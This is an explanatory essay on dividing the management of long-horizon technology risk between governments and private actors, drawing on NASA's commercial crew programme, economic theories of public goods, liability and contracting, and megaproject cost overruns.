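# Public agencies and private actors in managing long-term technology risk: who should do what

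## The question, the actors and the five tasks

Long-horizon technology risk is possible serious harm from a technology that may come years or decades after the decisions that cause it. Asbestos is a familiar example, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer candidates. Government agencies, companies, insurers, charities and universities all help manage such risks, but people disagree about who should do which part. The history of NASA, the American space agency, shows why this question is too complex to treat as a choice between "the government" and "the private sector", as people often do.

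From the early 1960s through the space shuttle, NASA decided how its crewed spacecraft would work. It wrote the requirements, oversaw every part of development, hired a contractor to build to its design criteria, and owned the result (Lueders, 2017). Now it tells companies what it needs, gives them a broad set of safety requirements, and buys rides on spacecraft that they design, own and operate (NASA, *What is Commercial Crew?*). McAlister (2022), in *NASA's Public Private Partnerships*, counted 10,000 to 12,000 requirements that NASA controlled for the shuttle, against about 650 for the commercial crew craft.

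But NASA kept the decision about whether a spacecraft is safe enough for its astronauts. It certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule only after years of tests and trial flights (NASA, 2020). In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule reached the International Space Station with leaking helium and faulty thrusters. Although Boeing owned the capsule, NASA ordered it back without a crew because experts could not agree that it was safe to ride home in (NASA, 2024). According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026), no astronaut will board a Starliner again before 2028.

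### What sets long-horizon risks apart

The harm from long-term technology risks comes late. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency dated the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and the first about CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. The agency also noted that prevention costs money now and everyone can see who is paying, while the cost of doing nothing comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. By then the managers and ministers who made the decision have usually moved on.

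A second volume followed in 2013. PreventionWeb's summary reported that some companies had hidden or ignored evidence of risk and that some scientists had played risks down, at times under pressure from vested interests. In five of the stories, however, a quick response succeeded. Neither firms nor experts seem naturally suited to guarding against these risks. But the 2001 volume covered hazards that turned out to be real, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often early warnings are false alarms.

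There is also little experience to learn from. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) use humanity's long survival to estimate the risk of extinction from natural disasters. Humans have been around for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the probability of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, which is less than 2%. So the natural risk is probably below 1 in 500 per century. Nobody can make such an estimate for a technology that is ten years old. Even for nuclear weapons, people rely on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during that crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

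Beckstead and Ord conclude that society cannot use trial and error to manage risks of human extinction or permanent ruin. Asbestos was a smaller risk, and society did learn from it, but slowly and only after it had harmed people. Some choices are also hard to undo. In a case study within Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss cooling the planet by pumping sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. If a government started doing this and then stopped abruptly, the planet might warm suddenly and catastrophically. They add that one country, or even one wealthy individual, could in principle decide to start.

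This leads to the third feature, which is that the victims are often not customers. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes between passengers and the general public in its rules for private spaceflight, *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*. Passengers must know the risks and consent to them, while the public, who have bought and signed nothing, should get "an acceptable level of safety". With long-horizon risks, almost everybody is in the public's position, including people not yet born.

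### The five tasks

The work of managing such a risk divides into five tasks.

Somebody has to *study* the risk, to find out what could go wrong and how likely that is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a current example, in which more than 100 experts pulled together the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what dangers it brings.

Somebody has to *build* the technology or the protection against it. SpaceX built both with Crew Dragon, a capsule with eight engines designed to carry the crew away from a failing rocket.

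Somebody has to *check* the result. NASA calls its check human rating and describes it as evaluating whether the total system can safely carry out its missions with people aboard, including getting the crew back from an emergency.

Setting and *enforcing* rules is a separate job from checking, because a checker who finds a fault may have no power to stop anything. The FAA can stop private launches. It also set requirements for crew qualifications and training after Congress called for them in a 2004 law.

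Finally, somebody has to *pay* for losses if harm occurs anyway. American launch companies must show that they have insurance or enough of their own money to cover damage to outsiders, up to a limit. Without such a rule, a firm may be judgement-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it might cause, and the threat of being sued then deters it too little. A company worth $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether its accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of damage.

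"Pay" in this list means compensation after the event. Who funds the studying, building, checking and enforcing beforehand is another question.

### The actors

| Actor | Who pays it | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, through the legislature; sometimes fees from the firms it regulates | The head of government, the legislature, the courts |
| Legislature | Taxpayers | Voters |
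| Firm | Customers and investors | Its owners, and regulators and courts where the law reaches |
| Insurer | Policyholders, through premiums | Its owners (sometimes the policyholders themselves) and insurance regulators |
| Think tank | Donors, foundations, research contracts | Its board and, in practice, its funders |
| Charity | Donors and foundations | Its trustees and the charity or tax authority |
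| University | Students, research grants, governments, endowments | Its governing body, its funders and, for the quality of research, other academics |

The middle column includes no one who will suffer from today's decisions in 2070 but cannot yet spend or vote. Legislatures come closest to representing the whole public, but Beckstead and Ord note that the interests of future generations are hard to bring into political decisions. A charity can work for thirty years on a danger that no customer would pay to hear about, but only while its donors stay interested.

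Two terms from economics help explain why the source of the money matters. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, and the usual argument is that markets will therefore supply too little of it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. If a factory saves money by letting asbestos dust drift over the neighbouring streets, the neighbours' illness is an externality. An externality can also be a benefit, as when one AI company publishes a safety method and its competitors use it for free.

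### Two kinds of contract

When a government wants something built, it usually hires a firm, and the contract determines who pays if the work costs more than estimated. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum and the contractor bears any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the government bears the overrun.

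If a job priced at 100 ends up costing 150, under a fixed-price contract the government pays 100 and the contractor loses 50. Under a cost-plus contract with an estimated cost of 100 and a fixed fee of 8, the government pays 158 and the contractor still earns 8. Only the fixed-price contractor gains by keeping costs down. If the job had cost 80, that contractor would have kept the 20 it saved, while the cost-plus contractor would again have earned 8.

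A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the cost estimated at a stated decision point, divided by that estimate. Both costs are normally in constant prices to exclude general inflation. The overrun is 50% under both contracts, but the contract determines who pays for it. The contract may also change the total cost by changing incentives, but that claim needs evidence.

Under real purchasing rules, the two types of contract differ less than in the example. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the current version of the US government's purchasing rules, a cost-plus contractor that exceeds the agreed ceiling without approval does so at its own risk. The figure of 158 therefore assumes that officials approved the extra spending, which they may well do to avoid leaving the bridge unfinished. The rules also ban fees set as a percentage of cost, since a contractor on those terms would earn more by spending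 more. A fixed price, meanwhile, covers only the work in the contract. NASA buys crew flights at fixed prices, but it will still pay another $359 million for Starliner upgrades and new rocket certifications, according to Fortune.

American policy now strongly favours fixed-price contracts. In April 2026, the presidential order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026) made them the default on the ground that cost-plus contracts give firms "little incentive to control costs". The order also acknowledges that cost-plus contracts can suit research and the early development of major systems. This exception matters for long-term risks because a firm cannot sensibly quote a price for a protection that nobody has yet invented. If an agency forces it to, the firm will either pad the quote or risk a loss.

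### Paying, doing and deciding

"Should this be public or private?" combines three questions: who pays for the work, who does it, and who decides. They can have different answers.

| | Who pays | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | NASA | Contractors build; NASA staff take a large part in testing and operation | NASA, on the goal, the design and safety |
| Crew Dragon flights for NASA | NASA and SpaceX share the development cost; NASA buys the flights | SpaceX | NASA, on the goal and on whether its astronauts fly; SpaceX, on the design |
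| Private spaceflight | The company and its passengers | The company | The company, on the design; the passengers, on their own risk; the FAA, on public safety |

The middle column changes less than one might expect. According to The Space Review, private firms built all the hardware for Mercury and Gemini, NASA's first two crewed programmes, and NASA spent a larger share of its budget on contractors than any other government agency. The big changes were in ownership and in who chose the design.

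Governments can also fund work without controlling it. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 of them nominated members of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content.

Two more terms apply to the "decides" column. In distributed expert work, many separate firms, think tanks, charities and universities choose their own approaches. In central planning, one public body chooses the goals, methods and schedule for everyone involved. The shuttle came close to central planning even though private firms built it. Commercial crew is a mixture, with a public goal and methods chosen by private firms.

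Considering the columns separately helps avoid some bad arguments. Wanting taxpayers to fund research on AI risk does not imply wanting officials to choose the methods. SpaceX's success with Crew Dragon is weak support for letting companies judge their own safety, because SpaceX did not make the final safety decisions on those flights.

### The cases and their limits

The evidence comes from seven cases. Four concern older technologies: public megaprojects (projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more and take years to build), NASA's purchase of cargo flights, its purchase of crew flights, and nuclear power. Three concern AI: early research on its risks, outside checks on frontier AI companies, and proposals for a single government-led project. Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models, and the outside checks on them come largely from third-party evaluators, organisations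 outside the developer that test or audit its models or safety practices. The cases were chosen because they split the five tasks between public and private actors in different ways. For the proposed government-led project, there are arguments but no results yet.

A single case can prove that something is possible. Before SpaceX sent astronauts to orbit in 2020, no private company had done so, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that one would. A case can also show how decisions were made, including who had the authority to say no and whether they used it.

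Cases are much weaker evidence that one arrangement beats another, because nobody assigns arrangements at random. McAlister, who worked on the commercial side of NASA, warns that his comparison of the two approaches does not make one better. He lists the conditions that the newer one relied on: no need for a technological breakthrough, likely customers besides NASA, steady demand from the space station, and a strong industry. Projects that met these conditions might also have gone well under the old contracts. In his slides, he also cites ten cancelled NASA programmes as reasons to change but omits the programmes that NASA completed, so readers cannot work out a failure rate from them.

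Crew Dragon and Starliner make a better comparison than most because NASA bought flights on both through the same programme, at fixed prices, and held both to its own certification. Crew Dragon was about to carry its fourteenth crew for NASA in the autumn of 2026. Wall (2026), in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*, reported that NASA was still uncertain when Starliner would be certified. The choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts does not explain this gap, since both contracts were fixed-price.

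Rare disasters are the hardest thing to learn about from the cases. Suppose an arrangement carries a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe every year, which most people would find intolerable. It would still have about an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one (0.99^20), so a clean record of that length is poor evidence of safety. We can learn more from the cases about cost, delay, and whether somebody with the power to act caught a problem in time.

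## The arguments for distributed expert work and for government planning

Some people want to leave technology risk to many separate experts, and others want a government to plan for it. Both sides rely mostly on a few arguments that economists, political scientists and philosophers have developed since 1945. These arguments conflict less than one might expect. Most apply to only some of the five tasks, and several depend on conditions that long-term risks don't meet.

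### Knowledge that no planner can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) accepted that somebody always has to plan. He asked whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately, and he argued that the answer depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of the knowledge people already have.

Some of that knowledge consists of general rules, like those of science. But people also know about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, and an estate agent knows of short-lived opportunities. Nobody can send this kind of knowledge to a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man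 on the spot".

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided enough of that knowledge. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it without being ordered to, though hardly any of them know the cause.

The point about local knowledge applies well to technology risk, but the point about prices applies poorly. An engineer who skipped a valve test on Friday knows something that won't appear in any quarterly return to a regulator. But no market sets a price on a slightly higher chance of disaster in 2070, so the engineer's manager has no price signal to reduce risk, as tin users have to use less tin. Prices can even mislead where there are externalities. For example, builders who go by the price of asbestos will use too much of it.

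Hayek also conceded that for scientific knowledge, "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position". Studying a long-horizon risk is largely scientific work, so his argument is weakest there. He added that the concession only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. That choice is hard in a young field, where few people have a track record, and if an agency relies on one panel and picks the wrong one, the whole country gets the wrong answer.

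### Several teams instead of one

A funder who can't tell which experts are right can back several. Suppose five teams work independently on a protection, and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. One working protection is enough for everybody, so the failures cost only money.

If each team has an independent 20% chance of success, each extra team adds less than the one before. The fifth raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 0.8^4 × 0.2, or about 8 percentage points, and the tenth by less than 3. If success is worth $1 billion, the fifth team is worth about $82 million and the tenth about $27 million. A sensible funder stops adding teams when the next one would cost more than the value it adds.

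The calculation also assumes that the teams fail for different reasons. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 67% to 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 39%. Researchers who trained in the same departments and apply to the same two foundations probably do share assumptions, so counting organisations is a poor way to measure diversity.

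Someone must also be able to tell whether a protection works. If one failed protection in ten looks as if it works, then each team has an 8% chance of producing a failed protection that looks sound, and with five teams the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.92^5, or 34%. This matters a great deal for a protection against something that may happen in forty years, but hardly at all for a cargo rocket, because a bad rocket soon fails in flight. For such protections, adding teams makes the outcome depend more on whoever checks their work.

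The teams in this arithmetic need not be private, since a government can fund five teams with rival approaches and a large company can put all its resources into one. The argument favours distributed work only if public agencies tend to settle on one plan early, which is a claim about how agencies behave.

### Many centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric systems, in which many bodies make decisions at different scales. Her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), describes her research on American policing, which she began when reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. She and her colleagues found that the best number of producers depended on the task, even within policing. Metropolitan areas with many separate departments were more efficient at direct services such as patrol,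 but for radio communications and crime laboratories, the more efficient areas had only a few producers.

Ostrom also showed that people who share a fishery or an irrigation system can often protect it without a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed features of the arrangements that lasted. Users helped make the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders.

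Long-horizon risks fit these conditions poorly. Small first penalties make sense when a first offence does little damage. Rules made by users work when those users would bear the harm, but with long-horizon risks they often would not. In later work on climate change, Ostrom acknowledged that separate local efforts can shift emissions elsewhere and allow free riding.

Her evidence counts against having one centre do every job, but it is not a case for private action, since most of the police departments she compared were public. It is compatible with a system in which several governments and many private bodies each do part of the work.

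### Public goods and who will pay for them

The standard argument for government funding comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's two-and-a-half-page paper *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) reports that critics attacked the paper on various grounds, but that it prompted a large body of further research.

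For an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys until one more loaf is worth no more to them than it costs. With a public good, everybody receives the same amount, so the right test adds up what one more unit is worth to each person:

benefit to person 1 + benefit to person 2 + … + benefit to person n = cost of one more unit

Suppose a protection costs $50 million and is worth $10 to each of 10 million people. The total benefit is $100 million, so society gains $50 million. But a firm that would receive 1% of the benefit would get only $1 million from it, so it won't build the protection. Fifty such firms could just cover the cost if each paid its full $1 million, but each would rather let the others pay. Asking people how much they value the protection doesn't solve the problem, because, as Samuelson pointed out, they have a selfish reason to understate how much they want a public good.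 A tax of $5 per person would cover the cost and leave everyone $5 better off.

This argument implies that private actors will supply too little protection in total, but it doesn't imply that they will supply none or start later than governments. A party with a large enough share of the benefit will pay for protection alone. For example, an insurer that stood to save $60 million from the same protection would build it, even though everyone else would benefit for free. A charity whose donors care about strangers might do the same.

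Governments face a smaller version of the same problem. If the benefits are worldwide, a country that receives 5% of them values the $100 million protection at $5 million, so it has the same reason as the firm to wait for somebody else to provide it. Samuelson claimed that a better outcome exists, but he also assumed that somebody knows enough to find it, and Hayek objected that planners lack this knowledge. A tax of $5 a head is a good idea only if officials can tell that the protection is worth $10.

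The equation concerns only who should pay. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, the economist James Buchanan treated public supply itself as a choice between institutions. A legislature that funds a protection can still choose how to do so, for example through university grants or a prize.

### When one mistake is enough

Having more independent actors raises both the chance that somebody succeeds and the chance that somebody makes a mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

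A group of careful scientists can be quite dangerous if any one of them can decide alone to publish. Each somewhat misjudges the value of publishing, and the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. If ten scientists each have a 5% chance of wrongly publishing, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that actors in this position give weight to the others' views, for instance by talking before they act or accepting a vote. For a majority vote to be wrong, at least six of the ten would have to be wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about 3 in a million.

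Correlated errors change both numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misleading evidence is in circulation, and each actor who sees it has a 50% chance of being misled. Each actor still has a 5% chance of error overall. The chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead alone falls from 40% to about 10%, because the actors' mistakes now tend to happen together. But the chance that a majority wrongly votes to go ahead rises from almost nothing to nearly 4%. A central decision is still safer than ten separate ones in this example, though by a factor of less than three.

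So when actors share assumptions, their parallel research is less useful, but it is also less dangerous for them to make risky decisions separately. Whether a society should want many independent actors depends on what happens when one of them is wrong. A research team that follows a bad idea wastes its grant, while someone who releases an engineered pathogen puts everyone at risk.

Overcoming the unilateralist's curse does not always require a government. Ten laboratories that trust each other can agree to decide by vote. They need an authority if an eleventh laboratory refuses to join, but a national authority can't stop a laboratory abroad. Vetoes can also stop useful projects. If any of ten bodies can block a useful project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the project has a 40% chance of being blocked.

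### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

A government can leave firms free to act and make them pay for any harm they cause, or it can regulate them in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four conditions that help decide between the two.

Firms usually understand their own processes better than officials do. This favours liability over regulation, because a firm that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Administrative cost usually favours liability too, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators have to write rules and inspect firms that might never have hurt anyone. Regulation has the advantage when a firm might be unable to pay for the harm it causes or might escape being sued.

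Asbestos shows how a firm can escape liability for the harm it causes. By the time a worker falls ill, nobody may know which employer's dust caused the illness, or the employer may no longer exist. Nearly all long-term risks have this problem to some degree.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a firm that could cause harm exceeding its assets. Let x be what the firm spends on care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Let L be the harm and y the firm's assets. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, where the firm pays whenever it causes harm, a firm that cares only about expected costs minimises x + p(x)y. If y is 1% of L, the firm counts only 1% of the benefit of each reduction in risk.

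Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. Halving that risk is worth $500 million a year to society (0.05% of $1 trillion) but only $5 million a year to the firm (0.05% of $10 billion). If the safety measure costs $100 million a year, the firm will turn it down, although society would get back five times the cost.

Under the negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less than proper care, and Shavell showed that this gives a stronger incentive. If halving the risk counts as proper care, a firm that does so escapes liability and saves its entire expected loss of $10 million a year. This doubles what it is willing to spend on safety, but it still won't spend $100 million. A court would also have to know what proper care was, which is hard with a technology that nobody has used for long.

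Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) objected in *Litigation and Regulation* that inability to pay is mainly a problem with small firms, whereas governments often regulate large ones. This objection is fair for ordinary regulation, but liability is still inadequate in the example, where the firm is large by any normal standard and has assets equal to only 1% of the harm.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* examines whether firms with too few assets to cover the harm they cause may be too careful. This can happen because, after an accident, victims would claim any money the firm had saved by spending less on safety. With a 0.1% chance of an accident, however, this effect lowers the real cost of a dollar of care only to about 99.9 cents, which is too little to make up for a firm ignoring 99% of the harm.

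### Insurance, taxes and rules as remedies

Shavell considered several remedies, and all of them have gaps. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums. In the example, full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year, and a firm that could not earn that much from the activity would give it up, as it should. But if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is, insurance can make the firm less careful. Shavell imagined an electric utility worth $200 million that has to insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. If better training and more inspections don't lower its premium, it may spend less on them than it would have with its own $200 million at stake. It is also unclear who could insure a loss of $1 trillion, since an insurer with $50 billion would be judgement-proof too.

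A minimum-asset rule keeps out firms that can't pay, but it also excludes firms that could cover the expected harm though not the worst case. Holding parent companies liable helps when they have money and can control the subsidiary. The threat of prison can deter managers who have nothing else to lose, but prosecution and imprisonment are costly.

A tax equal to the expected harm would also give the firm in the example the right incentive, since halving the risk would cut its yearly bill by $500 million. But the government would have to know that the risk is 0.1%. Shavell (2011) observed in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability needs no such estimate, because the firm pays for whatever harm occurs. In his model, where the only flaw in liability is that some injurers escape suit, the best policy is to use liability fully and add a tax for the expected harm that liability misses.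 For new technologies, liability misses most of the expected harm, and the government lacks the estimate it would need to set the tax.

Direct regulation works even on a firm with no assets, because the firm must take the required precautions before it may operate. But a regulator can require only the precautions it knows about, and a firm that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because they have opposite weaknesses.

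Another objection is that very rare accidents may not justify a permanent regulator. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this point in favour of lawsuits, which cost little while nothing goes wrong. The objection is good when the harm is moderate, but when the expected harm is $1 billion a year, a regulator that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it reduces the risk by 5%.

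### What a contract leaves out

Liability and regulation concern firms that act on their own account. When the government is the customer, it also has to choose between hiring a contractor and using its own staff. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modeled that choice in *The Proper Scope of Government*. In their model, no contract can specify everything the government wants. If one could, contractors and public employees would deliver the same results.

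In the model, the person running a service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), in ways that the contract doesn't forbid. Quality work produces a gain of β(i) after its running costs. Society wants to maximise

c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i

A contractor controls the facility, so it can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. It ignores the resulting loss of quality, b(e), because the government bears it. To be paid for an improvement, however, the contractor has to negotiate a new price, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally.

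A public employee needs permission for changes of either kind. The official who gives permission cares about lost quality, so b(e) now affects the decision. But the government could replace the employee and still carry out part of the idea. The fraction it could not carry out without them is λ, which is between 0 and 1. The employee splits the gain from that fraction equally with the government, and so receives only λ/2 of any gain.

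Each person keeps working until one more unit of effort brings them exactly one unit of benefit. Writing c′(e) for the extra saving from a little more effort, and likewise for the others, this gives:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

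The contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public employee does too little of both, and improves quality less than the contractor does unless λ is 1.

A numerical example shows how large the differences can be. Let c(e) = 24√e, b(e) = e, β(i) = 12√i and λ = 2/3, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Best for society | Contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
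| Effort on cutting costs | 36 | 144 | 9 |
| Money saved | 144 | 288 | 72 |
| Quality lost | 36 | 144 | 9 |
| Effort on improving quality | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Quality gained | 72 | 36 | 24 |
| Net gain to society | 108 | 27 | 74 |

The contractor saves four times as much money as the public employee, but the lost quality and the effort cancel out the contractor's entire saving, so the public employee does more good.

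Small changes to the example reverse the result. If cost-cutting did no damage, the contractor would produce a net gain of 171 and the public employee 100. The contractor would also win, by 243 to 234, if the damage remained but quality work were three times as productive. Hart and colleagues prove more generally that contractors do better when cost-cutting does little damage to quality, or when there is little scope for cost-cutting and public employees have weak incentives. They also prove that public provision does better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public employees are hard to replace.

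They applied the model to prisons, which they thought suited public provision. American private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner. In Tennessee, a state review rated one private and two public prisons highly, but over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 in the public ones. The state suspected that the prisons recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are a very small sample, so the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it. They thought weapons suited private provision, because a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and new ideas are valuable.

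Hart and colleagues assume in their model that the official can see the lost quality, even though a court could not verify it. That assumption may not hold for long-term risks. If a thinner safety margin raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the official probably can't see the loss either. The public employee can then trim the margin as freely as the contractor, though the employee still has less to gain by doing so. Public ownership therefore protects safety only if someone in government can detect the loss.

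Another of the paper's arguments applies better to catastrophic risks. If a government suspects a general of planning to misuse nuclear weapons, it can dismiss him at once. If a private company owned the weapons, the government would have to wait until the company clearly broke its contract, which might be too late. This argument supports public control where early intervention matters, whether or not public employees are careful or efficient.

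Competition can also correct the contractor's incentives if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. It helps much less when customers can't see the risk and the risk mostly threatens other people.

### How governments fail

Ministers have shorter horizons than society does, but the arguments for government usually assume an official who knows enough and wants what society wants. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a minister who ignores it has a 99.6% chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. The minister's possible loss is also limited, much like that of the judgement-proof firm, because voters can remove a minister from office but can't recover $1 trillion in damages.

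Evidence suggests that voters reinforce the problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with American presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters are probably no more far-sighted about a technology that has never hurt them than about floods and storms, which are familiar and frequent.

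Industries can also capture their regulators. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that firms often seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves, for example to keep out competitors. The public has trouble resisting because good regulation is a public good, so people put too little effort into getting it. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $40 million and benefit 10 million people by $10 each. The industry has a reason to spend up to $40 million on defeating the rule, and no citizen has a selfish reason to spend more than $10 on defending it. A charity can help by campaigning for the rule, which is one way private work improves public work.

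Officials may also lack the expertise or the motivation to use powers they already have. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey detention centre that a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. The company broke its contract by failing to train guards properly, and when a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had staff on the premises but did not do what it could to enforce the contract. The safety of a new technology is far harder to check than whether guards have been trained.

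Politicians' self-interest can also distort the choice between contractors and public employees. In an extension of the model, a corrupt politician favours privatising, because a contractor will pay a larger bribe for a secure contract than an employee will for a job the government can take away. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs favours keeping the work in-house. So a government's preference for contractors or employees may be weak evidence of which is better, and the direction of the bias depends on the country.

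### Predictions for the five tasks

The arguments make different predictions for each task, and on some tasks they agree.

| Task | Arguments for distributed work | Arguments for government |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Separate groups find risks that an official panel would miss, provided that they do not all share one funder's assumptions. | Private groups may start first, but the work stays too small until taxpayers fund it. |
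| Build | Several competing builders succeed more often and more cheaply than one, where the buyer can test the result. | Contractors cut whatever the contract leaves out, including safety margins. Where building is itself dangerous, more builders mean more chances of disaster. |
| Check | Checkers need inside knowledge, so people close to the work find faults that a distant agency misses. | A checker whom the developer pays will economise on thoroughness, because nobody can write thoroughness into a contract. |
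| Enforce | Firms keep their own rules when they share the losses and can watch each other. | Voluntary rules fail as soon as one important firm stays out, so somebody needs the legal power to stop it. |
| Pay | Insurers reward careful firms with lower premiums, up to the size of loss that they can cover. | Beyond that size the public pays, whether or not a law says so, and firms take too little care unless a regulator makes them. |

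The predictions conflict most about building. If contractors do well only when the buyer can specify and test what it wants, NASA should have had a smoother time buying cargo flights than crew flights, because it is much harder to test whether a capsule will keep people alive in a rare emergency. If ownership alone explains waste, public megaprojects should overrun far more than private ones of the same kind.

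The government side has the stronger theory of enforcement, but its prediction is easier to refute. A single industry that policed itself for decades without a regulator behind it would count heavily against that prediction. A regulator that had full legal powers but failed to use them would show that legal authority is not enough, but would leave open whether private actors could have done the job without that authority.

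## Public megaprojects: cost overruns and whether ownership explains them

Large public projects often cost far more than promised, and people who distrust government planning cite these overruns. But overruns count against public ownership only if private projects of the same kind do better, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

### How large the overruns are

Much of the evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar. In 2002, he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices. They compared each project's construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate decision-makers had when they approved it. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The average overrun across all projects was 28%, and about nine in ten cost more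 than estimated. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. In *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2004) used the same sample to look for causes.

Projects that took longer tended to have larger cost overruns. Among projects that took less than 13 years, each extra year between approval and opening came with another 4.64 percentage points of overrun, or about $46 million on a $1 billion project. Delay probably does raise costs, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded, but overruns could also cause delay, since a project that runs short of money slows down. Project length explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns.

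Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, analysed a much larger collection of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They also compared benefits with forecasts, usually for a project's first year of use.

| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefits compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 11% lower |
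| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 58% lower |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 34% lower |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 19% lower |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 6% lower |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 1% lower |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 4% lower |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 4% lower |

(For dams, their text gives an overrun of 85% instead of 96%.)

Underestimated costs and overestimated benefits compound each other. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £150 million. With the average errors for rail, it costs £140 million and brings benefits of £99 million. It therefore returns about 71p for every pound spent, instead of the expected £1.50.

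That example assumes that both errors affect the same railway, but Flyvbjerg and Bester had both cost and benefit figures for only 327 of their projects. They report that in 80% of cases, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than estimated but had benefits 90% higher than forecast.

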